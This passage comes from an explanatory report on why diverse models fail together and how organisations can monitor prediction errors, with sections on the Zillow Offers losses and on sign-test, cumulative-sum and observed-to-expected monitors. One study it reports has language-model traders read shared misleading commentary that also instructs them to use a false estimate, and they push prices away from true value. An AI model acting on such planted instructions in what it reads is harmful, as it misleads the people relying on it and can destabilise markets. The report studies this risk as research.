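The number of tasks that no route repaired rose from 77 to 117, an increase of 2.4 percentage points (interval 1.0 to 3.8), while the change in the average failure rate was compatible with zero. If the eight routes failed independently at these rates, they would all fail together on at most about 1.5% of tasks. Joint failure was already well above that level when the corruptions were separate, and hard tasks are a likely reason.

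The study did not meet its own criterion for confirming the result. The analysis weighted every task equally, although the plan called for weighting each group of tasks equally. The researchers also skipped a check that should have come before data collection, which the study would have failed. They made the comparisons in the table after the planned analysis, which measured how much failures concentrated on particular tasks. For repairs, that concentration was 13% higher with the same corruption (interval 6% to 20%). For noticing the corruption and for getting the final answer right, the intervals included 0%.

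The result is therefore tentative and applies to a strict definition of repair. A route could give the right final answer and still fail because it did not follow the required format. An organisation copying the design should choose a definition that corresponds to actual harm.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), an earlier study by the same pair, suggests that many shared faults have little effect. The study started with 395 models and 27,842 existing questions. The median agreement between two models, measured with CAPA, was 0.498. After the researchers adjusted for how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018.

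Most of the agreement was therefore consistent with shared difficulty. However, only about 4% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and Jo and colleagues showed that a flexible adjustment can absorb real dependence. On 1,500 new questions, ten models still had a small positive dependence across families after the adjustment.

The researchers then gave models either the same wrong input or independently chosen wrong inputs. In an older panel of nine models, joint failure was modestly higher when the wrong evidence was shared, although there was too little data to confirm an effect. In a newer panel of six models, the intervals included no change, but a test with only 100 questions would have missed a modest effect. Shared errors in the instructions had no clear effect in either panel.

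In a separate test, joint failure rose 4.3-fold (interval 3.4 to 5.9) when the models faced a severe conflict in their instructions. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation, which describes ordinary questions after allowing for their difficulty. Models' errors can appear almost unrelated on such questions even when the models share a weakness that only a particular kind of input reveals. It is unknown how often deployed models meet conflicts this severe.

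Zinner and Beacon Bot had also predicted that giving models different sources of evidence would do more to keep them from failing together than replacing one model with another, but both of their tests contradicted this. The result shows that a remedy needs the same testing as the original system. It isn't a general argument for buying more models, because the replacements changed several things at once, including the provider's setup.

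### AI traders that read the same commentary

When models act on a shared environment, their errors can change the conditions they all face next. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this with language models acting as traders.

The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a trader has a reason to buy. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to this gap. The part of a model's response that the gap did not explain was its residual. They then correlated the residuals of different models.

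A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021. Averaging many models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between their residuals. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, seven models would already reduce the variance to 0.0116, so adding more would lower it only slightly.

The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general benchmarks unrelated to trading. Capability and shared provider together explained 47% or 58% of the variation among the 21 pairs, depending on the benchmark, and nearly all the evidence was for an effect of capability. Sharing a provider had no significant effect, but at most four of the pairs could have come from the same company, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and found that both accuracy and a shared company made errors more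 alike. The 21 pairs also overlap, since each model belongs to six of them, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent observations would.

The residual also includes more than error, because it covers any reaction to price movements, volatility or analysts' views, and some of those reactions may be sensible. If every model buys a little less when prices are volatile, their residuals will be correlated even if buying less is the right decision. The floor of 0.010 is therefore a limit on how far averaging can smooth the models' behaviour, and doesn't measure how much money they would lose.

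Ross, So and colleagues built a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. Some traders placed random orders, and the others were copies of one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Net buying pushed the price up and net selling pushed it down. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

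Replacing random traders with language models steadily reduced the tracking error for all three models. Agreement helped here because the models agreed on something true. With only language models trading, the tracking error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders in response to a given gap.

The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every trader read each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the models still tracked the true value better than random traders did. When all eight pieces said that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high, the tracking error rose steeply with the share of language models. In a market made up entirely of language models, the error was five to seven times as high as in a market of only random traders. Every order moved the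 price towards the true value when the commentary was generic, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when it was misleading.

The misleading commentary also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow bad instructions. It had no run in which some traders heard that the estimate was too high and others heard that it was too low, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from false information and how much from everyone having the same false information. The market experiments also used copies of one model at a time, so they don't directly test whether a mixture of more capable models would be riskier than a mixture of weaker ones.

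The study's mathematical analysis divides each trader's residual into a component shared by its model family, one shared by all traders and one specific to that trader. If these have variances of 4, 3 and 3, the residuals of two traders have a correlation of 0.7 when they come from the same family and 0.3 when they come from different families. Mixing many families can remove the family component from the average residual, but the component shared by all traders remains. In the simulation, that component came mainly from giving all traders the same starting cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at similar times. A stress test that varies only the models would miss such a cause.

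The simulation has only three to five runs per condition, and its market is much simpler than a real one, with a single asset whose true value doesn't depend on trading and no experienced competitor who profits by betting against the commentary. Such a competitor could shrink the error, while borrowed money and forced sales, which are also missing, could enlarge it. The simulation shows that shared misinformation can turn traders that stabilise prices into traders that destabilise them, but it can't be used to estimate how likely or how large such an event would be in an actual market. A firm can't observe how many of its competitors rely on the same commentary, which is one reason for supervision across firms.

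### Changes that nobody listed

A stress test covers only the changes on its list. Its results help predict how models will handle other changes only if models that perform well under one change also perform well under others.

In an encouraging older study, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on familiar and shifted data. On many shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicted its accuracy on shifted data, and this held for almost all the models. For 1,060 models tested on one new set of photographs, accuracy on the familiar data explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on the new set, after a standard rescaling of both. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same trend as deep neural networks.

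Models therefore usually keep their ranking, and an organisation is unlikely to avoid the loss of accuracy by switching to another type of model. But similar losses don't show that models fail together, since the models may be wrong on different images.

The pattern had exceptions. On images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Most of these experiments also changed the images but kept the correct labels the same. When a regime change alters the relation between inputs and correct labels, a model that learned the old relation especially well may make worse errors than others.

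Later work makes it harder to generalise from one test to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models from two families to judge how one sentence relates to another and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. They checked whether unusually good results on one dataset during training went with unusually good results on another, after accounting for ordinary accuracy. The relation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the same pair could change sign from one model to another. One large model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

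The two results are compatible because Boglioni and colleagues followed individual models through training, while Miller and colleagues compared many finished models. Ordinary accuracy predicts a good deal about performance after a change. After accounting for ordinary accuracy, performance on one change predicts little about performance on another. The evidence from Boglioni and colleagues covers only one task and models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it is enough to make passing a single stress test weak evidence that a model will handle other changes.

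An organisation can check how well its test results predict shared failures under changes it hasn't tested. It can set aside one known change, use the results from the others to predict which models will fail together under it, and then run the test. If the predictions are poor, predictions for unforeseen changes are unlikely to be better. It helps if someone who didn't build the models chooses which change to set aside.

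Organising the list by what models share also helps it cover unlisted events, because these often affect the models through an input, supplier or assumption that is on the list. In 2019, a power company did not need to foresee a pandemic to ask what would happen if weekday demand began to look like Saturday's. Testing the shared component can show which models would fail together, though the real event may be larger or disturb several components at once.

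None of these tests gives the probability of a change that isn't on the list. But a company can still calculate how much it would lose if every model were wrong in the same direction on the same cases, whatever the cause. If the company could not survive that loss, a low rate of joint failure in the tests is not enough reason to accept the risk, and the company needs to limit the decisions themselves, for example by capping the number of purchases per week.

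## Tracing errors through a chain of decisions: Zillow Offers

Many business decisions combine several estimates, and a manager sometimes adjusts the result. Errors in these steps can offset each other. An organisation can see this only if it records the signed error of every step and of the final figure.

Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in a business with this structure. From 2018, its Zillow Offers division bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing the division because it could not predict home prices accurately enough. Investors who sued the company allege that managers had also been raising offers above the pricing system's recommendations.

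### A record of every link

The court order *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the investors' description of how Zillow arrived at an offer. A model called the Zestimate estimated the home's current value, and a pricing expert adjusted that figure. Other models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as an initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert. Zillow's profit also depended on the cost of renovating, holding and selling the home.

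A useful record for such a business has one row per home and keeps every estimate as it stood on the day of the offer. Adjustments go in their own columns, because if someone overwrites the model's figure with the adjusted one, nobody can tell later whether the model or the adjustment was wrong. Once the home sells, the company fills in the actual price and costs and calculates the signed error of each estimate.

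The estimate of a home's current value is hard to check because nobody observes the true value on the day of the offer. The company must work backwards from the resale price, using a local price index and subtracting the value the renovation added. A manager's adjustment has no separate outcome to compare it with, so the company can only record its size and check whether the offers would have been more accurate without it.

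In an invented example, a home will eventually resell for $400,000. The company aims to break even, so it offers the resale price it expects minus the $30,000 it expects to spend on renovation, holding and selling. In June, prices are accelerating and the model predicts $384,000, which is 4% too low. Managers want to buy more homes, so they add $24,000 (6% of $400,000) to the model's figure, an increase called an overlay. The company now bases its offer on a resale price of $408,000, which is 2% too high.

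By October, price growth has slowed, but the model still projects growth at the summer's pace. For a similar home, it predicts $412,000, which is 3% too high. The overlay hasn't changed, so the company acts on a price of $436,000, which is 9% too high. Contractors have also become scarce, and the costs come to $38,000.

| Signed error | June offer | October offer |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | −$4,000 | $0 |
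| Price growth until resale | −$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| Overlay | +$24,000 | +$24,000 |
| Resale price the company acts on | +$8,000 (2%) | +$36,000 (9%) |
| Renovation, holding and selling costs | $0 | −$8,000 |
| Loss on the home | $8,000 | $44,000 |

The error for costs is negative because the company underestimated them, and this adds to the loss. On 1,000 such homes, the loss would rise from $8 million to $44 million.

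In June, the company is relying on large errors to cancel. The absolute values of the first three errors add up to $40,000, five times the net error. The June loss is small enough to look like ordinary bad luck, so the company can see this reliance only if it has kept the errors separate.

The record also helps settle arguments about blame. Between June and October, the error in the resale price grew by 7 percentage points, entirely because the model's forecast changed. But the overlay was still the largest error in October, accounting for 6 of the 9 points.

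Individual homes sell for more or less than expected for many reasons, so the company should average each link's error over all the homes sold in a week or month. Statistical tests on those averages can help distinguish a lasting change from noise.

### What Zillow reported

On Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), the chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the business needed to forecast home prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow had set a limit that the average return on a home should stay within 200 basis points (2%) of break-even. The return was +576 basis points in the second quarter of 2021, and Zillow expected between −500 and −700 for the fourth.

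Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, said the company decided after the first quarter to buy homes faster, at a time when its forecasts were not keeping up with rising prices. He said prices rose much more slowly in the second half of the year, and by then Zillow had agreed to pay more for many homes than it expected to receive after selling costs.

Zillow also bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter but sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The value of the homes on its books rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*.

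On 18 October, Zillow confirmed that it would stop making new purchases for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog in renovations and a shortage of labour and supplies. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the division and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of the homes it owned by about $304 million, or about 7%, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own.

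Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February that its actual fourth-quarter return was −619 basis points, a loss of $24,738 per home. However, the further write-downs came to only $93 million because homes sold for more than the company had expected in November. Zillow's price expectations had therefore been too low in the spring, too high by the autumn and too low again in November.

The February letter also reports an average gross profit of $1,714 per home for the same quarter in which the average return was a loss of $24,738. Gross profit leaves out some costs, and the earlier write-down had already reduced the book cost of many of the homes. Because gross profit can therefore hide pricing errors, a record of those errors should use the price the company originally paid.

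### What the investors allege and what the courts have decided

The investors allege that Zillow was missing its purchase targets and started Project Ketchup to catch up with its competitors. From late May or early June until August 2021, they say, managers raised offers across all markets by an average of 400 to 800 basis points above what the algorithm and the pricing analysts had recommended. Some former employees put the increase at up to $100,000 per home. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the increases and 7,359 in the three quarters after they began.

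According to the complaint, Zillow then tried to recover some of the money by ordering smaller renovations and paying contractors less. Many contractors turned down the work, unfinished homes piled up, and Zillow had to hold them longer.

Zillow disputes this account. It argued in court that these price adjustments were no different from adjustments to its models. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the Supreme Court to hear its appeal, described them as manual adjustments to the pricing algorithms "to improve their accuracy". Someone with a record of each home could test that description. In the invented example, the overlay improves accuracy in June, when it turns an error of −4% into one of +2%, but reduces it in October, when it turns an error of +3% into one of +9%.

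No court has decided how large the overlays were or whether Zillow misled its investors. In December 2022, the district court allowed most of the case to proceed, but at that stage it had to accept the investors' factual allegations as true. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the same court allowed people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 to sue as a group. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. The docket of *Zillow Group, Inc., et al. v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that on 5 October 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal.

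On 28 October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. Insurance will cover about $48 million, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). The settlement still needs a judge's approval, and the investors' law firm said it would ask for preliminary approval (Hagens Berman, 2026). If the settlement takes effect, there will be no trial to establish how much each link in the chain contributed to the losses.

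### How sellers choose which errors become purchases

A model's errors in estimating home prices may not cancel out, even when the market is stable and the model is right on average. Homeowners are more likely to refuse an offer that is too low, so the company ends up buying mostly homes it has overvalued, which economists call adverse selection.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 offers, half of them 5% too high and half 5% too low. Owners accept 16% of the high offers and 4% of the low ones. The company buys 80 overpriced homes and 20 underpriced ones, so on average it pays 3% too much, although the average error across all its offers is zero. Making more offers doesn't reduce this 3%.

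The acceptance rates are invented, but the overall rate of 10% matches Barton's statement that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to the company.

In *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that a simple statistical model explained iBuyers' prices well, and that these companies chose markets where automated valuations were relatively accurate. They argue that a fast offer misses features of a home that are hard to capture in an algorithm, which exposes the company to adverse selection. An owner knows about the damp basement or noisy neighbour, for example, but the company may not.

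Competition can make this worse, because a seller with several offers will usually take the highest. If three companies make unbiased offers whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, the highest offer is on average 4.2% too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure falls to 2.7%, because the offers differ less. Similar models weaken this effect, but they also make the companies more likely to overvalue the same homes.

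A company can allow for adverse selection by lowering all its offers, but then some owners who would have accepted will refuse. The allowance also becomes outdated when the market changes. Suppose growth slows and every offer in the example becomes 3 percentage points higher relative to the home's value, so half are 8% too high and half are 2% too low. If owners now accept 24% of the high offers and 8% of the low ones, the company buys 160 homes instead of 100 and overpays by an average of 5.5%. The total overpayment almost triples, although the forecast errors have shifted by only 3 points.

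This is also why accuracy on past sales can be a poor guide to profit. Barton said that Zillow had tested its ability to forecast prices using historical data and countless simulations. Testing a model on open-market sales measures how well it values homes in general, but not how well it values the homes whose owners will accept its offers, unless the simulation also includes the owners' choices.

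A company can measure the effect of adverse selection by keeping declined offers in its record. Many of those homes later sell to someone else, often at a price that becomes public. After adjusting for its own renovations and for price changes between the offer and the sale, the company can compare its average error on homes it bought with its average error on homes it didn't. If the gap is stable, adverse selection is probably a steady cost. If both errors rise together, the forecasts have probably become too high.

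### What Zillow could have noticed, and when

According to former employees cited by the investors, Zillow had concluded by mid-June that it was underestimating how fast homes were gaining value. On 15 June, it announced a new version of the Zestimate that would respond more quickly to market trends. The new version should have reduced the forecast error, which would have made an overlay meant to offset the old error too large. A company that changes its model while an overlay is in place needs to recalculate the overlay on the same day.

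The clearest public warning came on 5 August, when Zillow reported a second-quarter return of +576 basis points, nearly three times the guardrail's upper limit. Since the company aimed to break even, the unexpected profit was as much a prediction error as a loss would have been. In September, Jeremy Wacksman, then chief operating officer, said that a "good chunk" of the return came from rising home prices and that some of the other improvements would last.

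The profit also showed how large the forecast errors could be. If a model's forecasts can be about 6% too low when price growth speeds up, the company should consider what would happen if they were 6% too high when growth slows down. Two-sided limits are meant to flag errors in both directions, but it is tempting to ignore the errors that make the company money.

Zillow responded to the unexpected profit. On its August earnings call, it said it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market", had strengthened its offers, and expected to return to its target range in the second half of the year. Raising offers is a reasonable response to forecasts that have been too low, but the second-quarter profit came from homes that Zillow had mostly bought months earlier, and an offer made in August might not lead to a resale until the winter. Zillow therefore needed rules, set in advance,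 for reducing or ending a manual correction based on the spring's errors as new results came in.

By the third quarter, Zillow was buying about 105 homes a day but getting sales results on only about 33. Waiting a month for more sales data would have meant buying about 3,200 more homes.

Asking prices could have given an earlier signal than completed sales. On 31 October, the investment bank KeyBanc used listings to report that Zillow was asking less for many homes than it had paid. Zillow could have made the same comparison for every home on the day it went on the market. For homes still waiting for renovation, it could have compared its latest estimate of the resale price with the one it made when it bought the home. A fall in most of these estimates would have been a reason to slow down, although a model that was still too optimistic would have understated the fall.

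Bank of America also looked for overpayment, using more than 300 homes that Zillow had for sale. Fortune (2021) reported that the prices Zillow paid in Austin were up an average of 27% a year since the homes were last sold, while prices in the city had risen an average of 6% a year over the previous five years. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because prices had recently been rising much faster than 6% a year. Homes still on the market are also more likely to be overpriced than those that have already sold.

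The rest of the industry also provided evidence. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median iBuyer markup, the difference between the purchase and resale prices, fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. In several metropolitan areas, the typical home resold for less than the iBuyer had paid. Zillow sold about half as many homes that quarter as its largest competitor, Opendoor, so its own pricing probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

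### Forecasts, managers or capacity

The second-quarter return is good evidence that the forecasts were unreliable even without the alleged overlays. Most of the homes sold that quarter must have come from offers made before late May, so the overlays can't explain why the return was so far from break-even. The November estimates turned out too pessimistic, which is further evidence that Zillow struggled to predict prices in either direction.

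However, prices were still rising when Zillow announced its losses, and a slowdown alone does not cause a large loss on a home bought at its current value. For a large loss, the offer must have included growth that never came or an extra increase, or allowed too little for costs. Forecast errors could explain this, but so could overlays.

The alleged overlays were large compared with the fall in returns. Between the second and fourth quarters, the average return fell by 1,195 basis points. If every home sold in the fourth quarter had an overlay of 400 to 800 basis points, the overlays would account for roughly one to two thirds of that fall. This estimate is rough and relies on untested allegations, and the true share could be smaller because some of those homes may have had no overlay.

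The overlays may have increased both the overpayment on each home and the number of homes on which Zillow overpaid, because sellers accept more offers when the offers are higher. However, Zillow's lawyers argued that no facts showed its high offers had created demand, and the housing market was unusually active at the time.

Limited capacity explains the number of unsold homes better than it explains the loss on each one. A backlog adds holding costs, and a home may sell long after the date for which the model predicted its price. But in the fourth quarter Zillow completed 39% more renovations than in the third and sold 8,353 homes, when it had expected to sell about 5,000, and it still lost more than 6% on the average home. The investors also say Zillow cut contractors' pay to make up for high purchase prices, which would make overpaying a partial cause of the backlog.

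Zillow's competitors faced the same market in 2021. RISMedia (2021) reported that Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter and sold just under 6,000, so its inventory was also growing. Yet according to RealTrends, the net result per home improved in 2021 at both Opendoor and Offerpad, a smaller competitor, while Zillow's got worse even without the $304 million write-down. This suggests that something specific to Zillow contributed to its losses. However, the comparison divides each company's total profit or loss by the number of homes it sold, and Zillow was paying to hold about 10,000 homes while selling only about 3,000 a quarter. That would make its result per home look worse even if its pricing had been as good as its competitors'.

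Opendoor had similar trouble in 2022, when the average rate on a 30-year American mortgage rose from about 3% in January to about 7% in October. It reported a net loss of $928 million for the third quarter, largely because it had to write down the value of its unsold homes, and Offerpad also reported a loss. These results support Barton's argument that large forecasting errors would happen again and that a bigger business would have put too much money at risk.

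But the shock in 2022 was much larger than the one in 2021, when growth only slowed. Zillow most plausibly lost money because unreliable forecasts made the business fragile and buying so many homes at raised prices left it exposed to a fairly mild change. The public evidence is not detailed enough to divide the losses between the forecasts and the overlays, which would require the original forecast, the overlay and the resale price for each home.

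## Comparing predictions with realised outcomes

An organisation can compare its predictions with outcomes only if it saved the predictions when it made them. Recreating them later is risky because the model, its inputs and even the recorded outcomes may have changed.

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google published the estimates it had issued each week, and files of what each version of its model would have estimated for past weeks. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, found that the two didn't match. For 20 September 2009, the issued estimate was 4.254%, but the file for the 2009 model gave 1.458%. An archived copy of the website showed that the file contained the results of the 2008 model, so anyone who had used it to calculate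 the 2009 model's errors would have been evaluating the wrong model.

### The prediction log

A prediction log has one entry for each prediction. The organisation fills in everything except the outcome when the model makes the prediction. Here is an invented entry for a shop that forecasts milk sales:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time of prediction | Shop 12, milk, 3 May, 06:00 | Matching the prediction to its outcome |
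| What the model is predicting | Crates sold on 10 May | Fixing in advance what counts as the outcome |
| Predicted value | 120 | Calculating the signed error |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 10 | Putting errors from large and small shops on one scale |
| Model version | 4.2 | Telling a change of model from a change in conditions |
| Inputs as the model received them | Last week's sales, forecast of 14 °C | Finding broken inputs |
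| Decision | Ordered 135 crates | Showing manual adjustments and possible effects on the outcome |
| Outcome and date received | 131 on 11 May, corrected to 128 on 20 May | Separating forecast errors from corrections to the data |

A decision can limit the outcome used to check a prediction. If a model predicts that a shop will sell 120 crates but the shop orders only 100, it cannot sell 120, and the prediction will look too high even if customers wanted that many.

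The log should keep the first reported outcome as well as any corrections. Official US flu figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. Some report late, so a week's figure can change for several weeks afterwards. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared the first figures with the final ones. Outside the unusual 2012–13 season, the first figures had a mean squared error of 0.143, compared with 0.364 for Google's estimates. In one region, they were almost as inaccurate as Google's. An apparent forecast error can therefore be partly due to an error in the first reported outcome. CDC's *Data for forecasting and evaluation* includes the figures available in each week from 2009–10 to 2014–15, so researchers can reproduce comparisons as they would have looked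 at the time.

### Why accuracy can hide one-sided errors

Mean signed error shows whether a model tends to predict too high or too low, which accuracy and mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring sign) do not. Suppose a demand model's errors over four days are +5, −5, +5 and −5 crates, and a month later they are +5 every day. The mean absolute error is 5 both times, but the mean signed error has risen from 0 to +5, and the shop now orders 20 crates too many every four days.

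A classifier's accuracy can stay the same while its errors become more one-sided. If a fraud model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 transactions and misses 50 frauds, its accuracy is 90% and its total count of frauds is right. If it later wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 and misses 90, its accuracy is still 90%, but it undercounts fraud by 80 cases.

Google's engineers judged their flu model partly by the size of its errors. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that the mean absolute error of the national estimates was 0.30 percentage points from the launch in 2008 until the 2012–13 season. The engineers had not updated the model every year because the 2009 version had performed well. But from August 2011, that version's estimates were too high in nearly every week.

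Correlation between predictions and outcomes can also miss a one-sided error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, by Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, introduced the flu model and reported an average correlation of 0.97 between its estimates and the official figures for weeks not used to build it. This was good evidence that the estimates rose and fell with the flu, but weaker evidence that their level was right.

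### Three monitors for numerical predictions

A monitor is a rule that reads data from a running system and raises an alarm when they depart from what was expected. The sign test is the simplest one for signed errors. It counts how many of the last n errors are positive. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of k or more positive ones is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

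where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For nine or more positive errors out of ten, P is (10 + 1)/1,024, or about 1%. The monitor raises an alarm when P falls below a level chosen in advance.

The test ignores the size of the errors, so one extreme error can't trigger it. However, without adjustment it works only if positive and negative errors are normally about equally common. A model that correctly gives every loan a 5% chance of default has a small positive error on the 95% of loans that don't default. If 60% of a model's errors were positive in stable conditions, the calculation should use 60% instead of one half.

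Demand forecasters often use the tracking signal, which does take size into account:

tracking signal = (sum of the signed errors) / (mean absolute error)

For errors of +3, +5, −2, +4, +6 and +4, the sum is 20 and the mean absolute error is 4, so the signal is 5. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the signal goes beyond roughly +4 or −4. (Many forecasters subtract the forecast from the outcome, which reverses the sign.)

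If all n errors are positive, the tracking signal equals n, however large they are. A sudden failure therefore can't push it above 4 before the fifth period. The signal also produces more false alarms the longer it runs. For unbiased, independent and normally distributed errors, its standard deviation is about 1.25√n. After ten periods, this is about 4, so the signal is outside ±4 nearly a third of the time when nothing is wrong. Better options are to use a fixed number of recent periods, with limits that suit that number, or to give older errors less weight.

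The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, avoids this by subtracting a small allowance at every step. The analyst first standardises each signed error, by subtracting the mean error of a stable reference period and dividing by the standard deviation. If x_t is the standardised error of case t and the sum starts at zero, then

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The allowance k brings the sum back towards zero when errors are ordinary. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long series of negative errors can't delay a later alarm about positive ones. A second sum, with −x_t in place of x_t, detects predictions that are too low. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the shift the organisation wants to detect quickly.

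Suppose k is 0.5, the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 5, and every standardised error after a change is +1. Each case adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the sum goes 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on, and reaches 5.0 on the tenth case. None of these errors is remarkable by itself, since about one in six would be at least that large if nothing had changed. (If the rule required the sum to exceed 5, as it does in the chapter, the alarm would come on the eleventh case.)

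Dividing the chart's sum by the number of cases since it was last zero, then adding k, also gives an estimate of the shift's size. Here that is 5/10 + 0.5, or 1 standard deviation.

### Observed and expected events

For forecasts that are probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, the simplest monitor is the ratio of observed to expected events:

O/E = (number of events that happened) / (sum of the predicted probabilities)

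In the earlier example of ten grocery items, the expected number on the shelf was 9 and the shopper found 6, so the ratio is 6/9, or about 0.67. A ratio below 1 means the predictions were too high on average, which corresponds to a positive signed error.

If the probabilities are right and the cases are independent, the observed number has a standard deviation of √[Σp(1 − p)], where p is each case's predicted probability. For 1,000 loans with a 5% predicted chance of default, the expected number of defaults is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.9. If 70 borrowers default, the ratio of observed to expected defaults is 1.4 and the difference is 2.9 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

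In medicine, this ratio has revealed large errors. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, a model that predicts patients' risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died, a ratio of 0.73. By the end, the predicted risk was 7.6% and 2.8% died, a ratio of 0.37. A hospital with average results would by then have seemed to prevent almost two thirds of the expected deaths.

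A model can become this biased and still rank cases well, because ranking depends only on the order of the predictions. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model of severe tooth loss built on American survey data from 2016 and applied to later surveys. By 2024, the ratio had fallen from 1.006 to 0.789, but the chance that the model ranked a random person with severe tooth loss above a random person without it had barely changed, from 0.864 to 0.850. A company that monitored only the ranking would probably have missed the problem.

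The overall ratio can hide errors that cancel. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose true risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose true risk is 25%. With 100 patients of each kind, the model predicts about 100 events and about 100 happen, so the ratio is 1. Calculating the ratio separately for high and low predictions reveals the errors.

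The pattern across these groups also helps to choose a repair. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, in which the overall risk changes but the relative importance of the inputs doesn't, from structural drift, in which their relative importance changes too. Re-estimating the model's baseline risk corrects level drift, but structural drift requires re-estimating the whole model. In the paper's Polish intensive-care data, many individual risk factors changed in importance, but the model as a whole showed only level drift, partly because those changes offset each other.

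### Which monitor suits which change

The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm, assuming independent and normally distributed errors. The figures for single errors and for the cumulative-sum chart (k = 0.5, threshold = 5) come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The last column gives figures for a simple form of the sign test, calculated from the probability that a normally distributed error is positive.

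| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | One error beyond 3 standard deviations | Cumulative-sum chart | Eight errors in a row with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 255 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 59 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

A limit on single errors detects a sudden large shift fastest. The cumulative-sum chart detects a lasting shift of about one standard deviation much faster than the other two methods, even though it has the fewest false alarms. Organisations often run it together with a limit on single errors. The sign test is slower, but it is useful when errors have extreme values or their standard deviation is unknown.

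A cumulative-sum chart needs a smaller k to detect a slow drift, and a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare. If the predictions are probabilities, the analyst can simply compare O/E from one quarter or year to the next instead. Both methods need a fixed reference period, because if the analyst keeps recalculating the normal error from recent data, a slow drift gradually becomes part of what counts as normal.

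A change in one subgroup is easier to detect with a separate ratio or chart for that group. Suppose a lender predicts a 10% default rate for 900 existing customers and 100 new ones. If 90 existing customers and 20 new ones default, the overall ratio of actual to predicted defaults is 1.1, about one standard deviation above expected. Among new customers the ratio is 2.0, or 3.3 standard deviations above expected. But a lender that checks 50 subgroups will find some large deviations by chance, so its alarm thresholds must allow for the number of checks.

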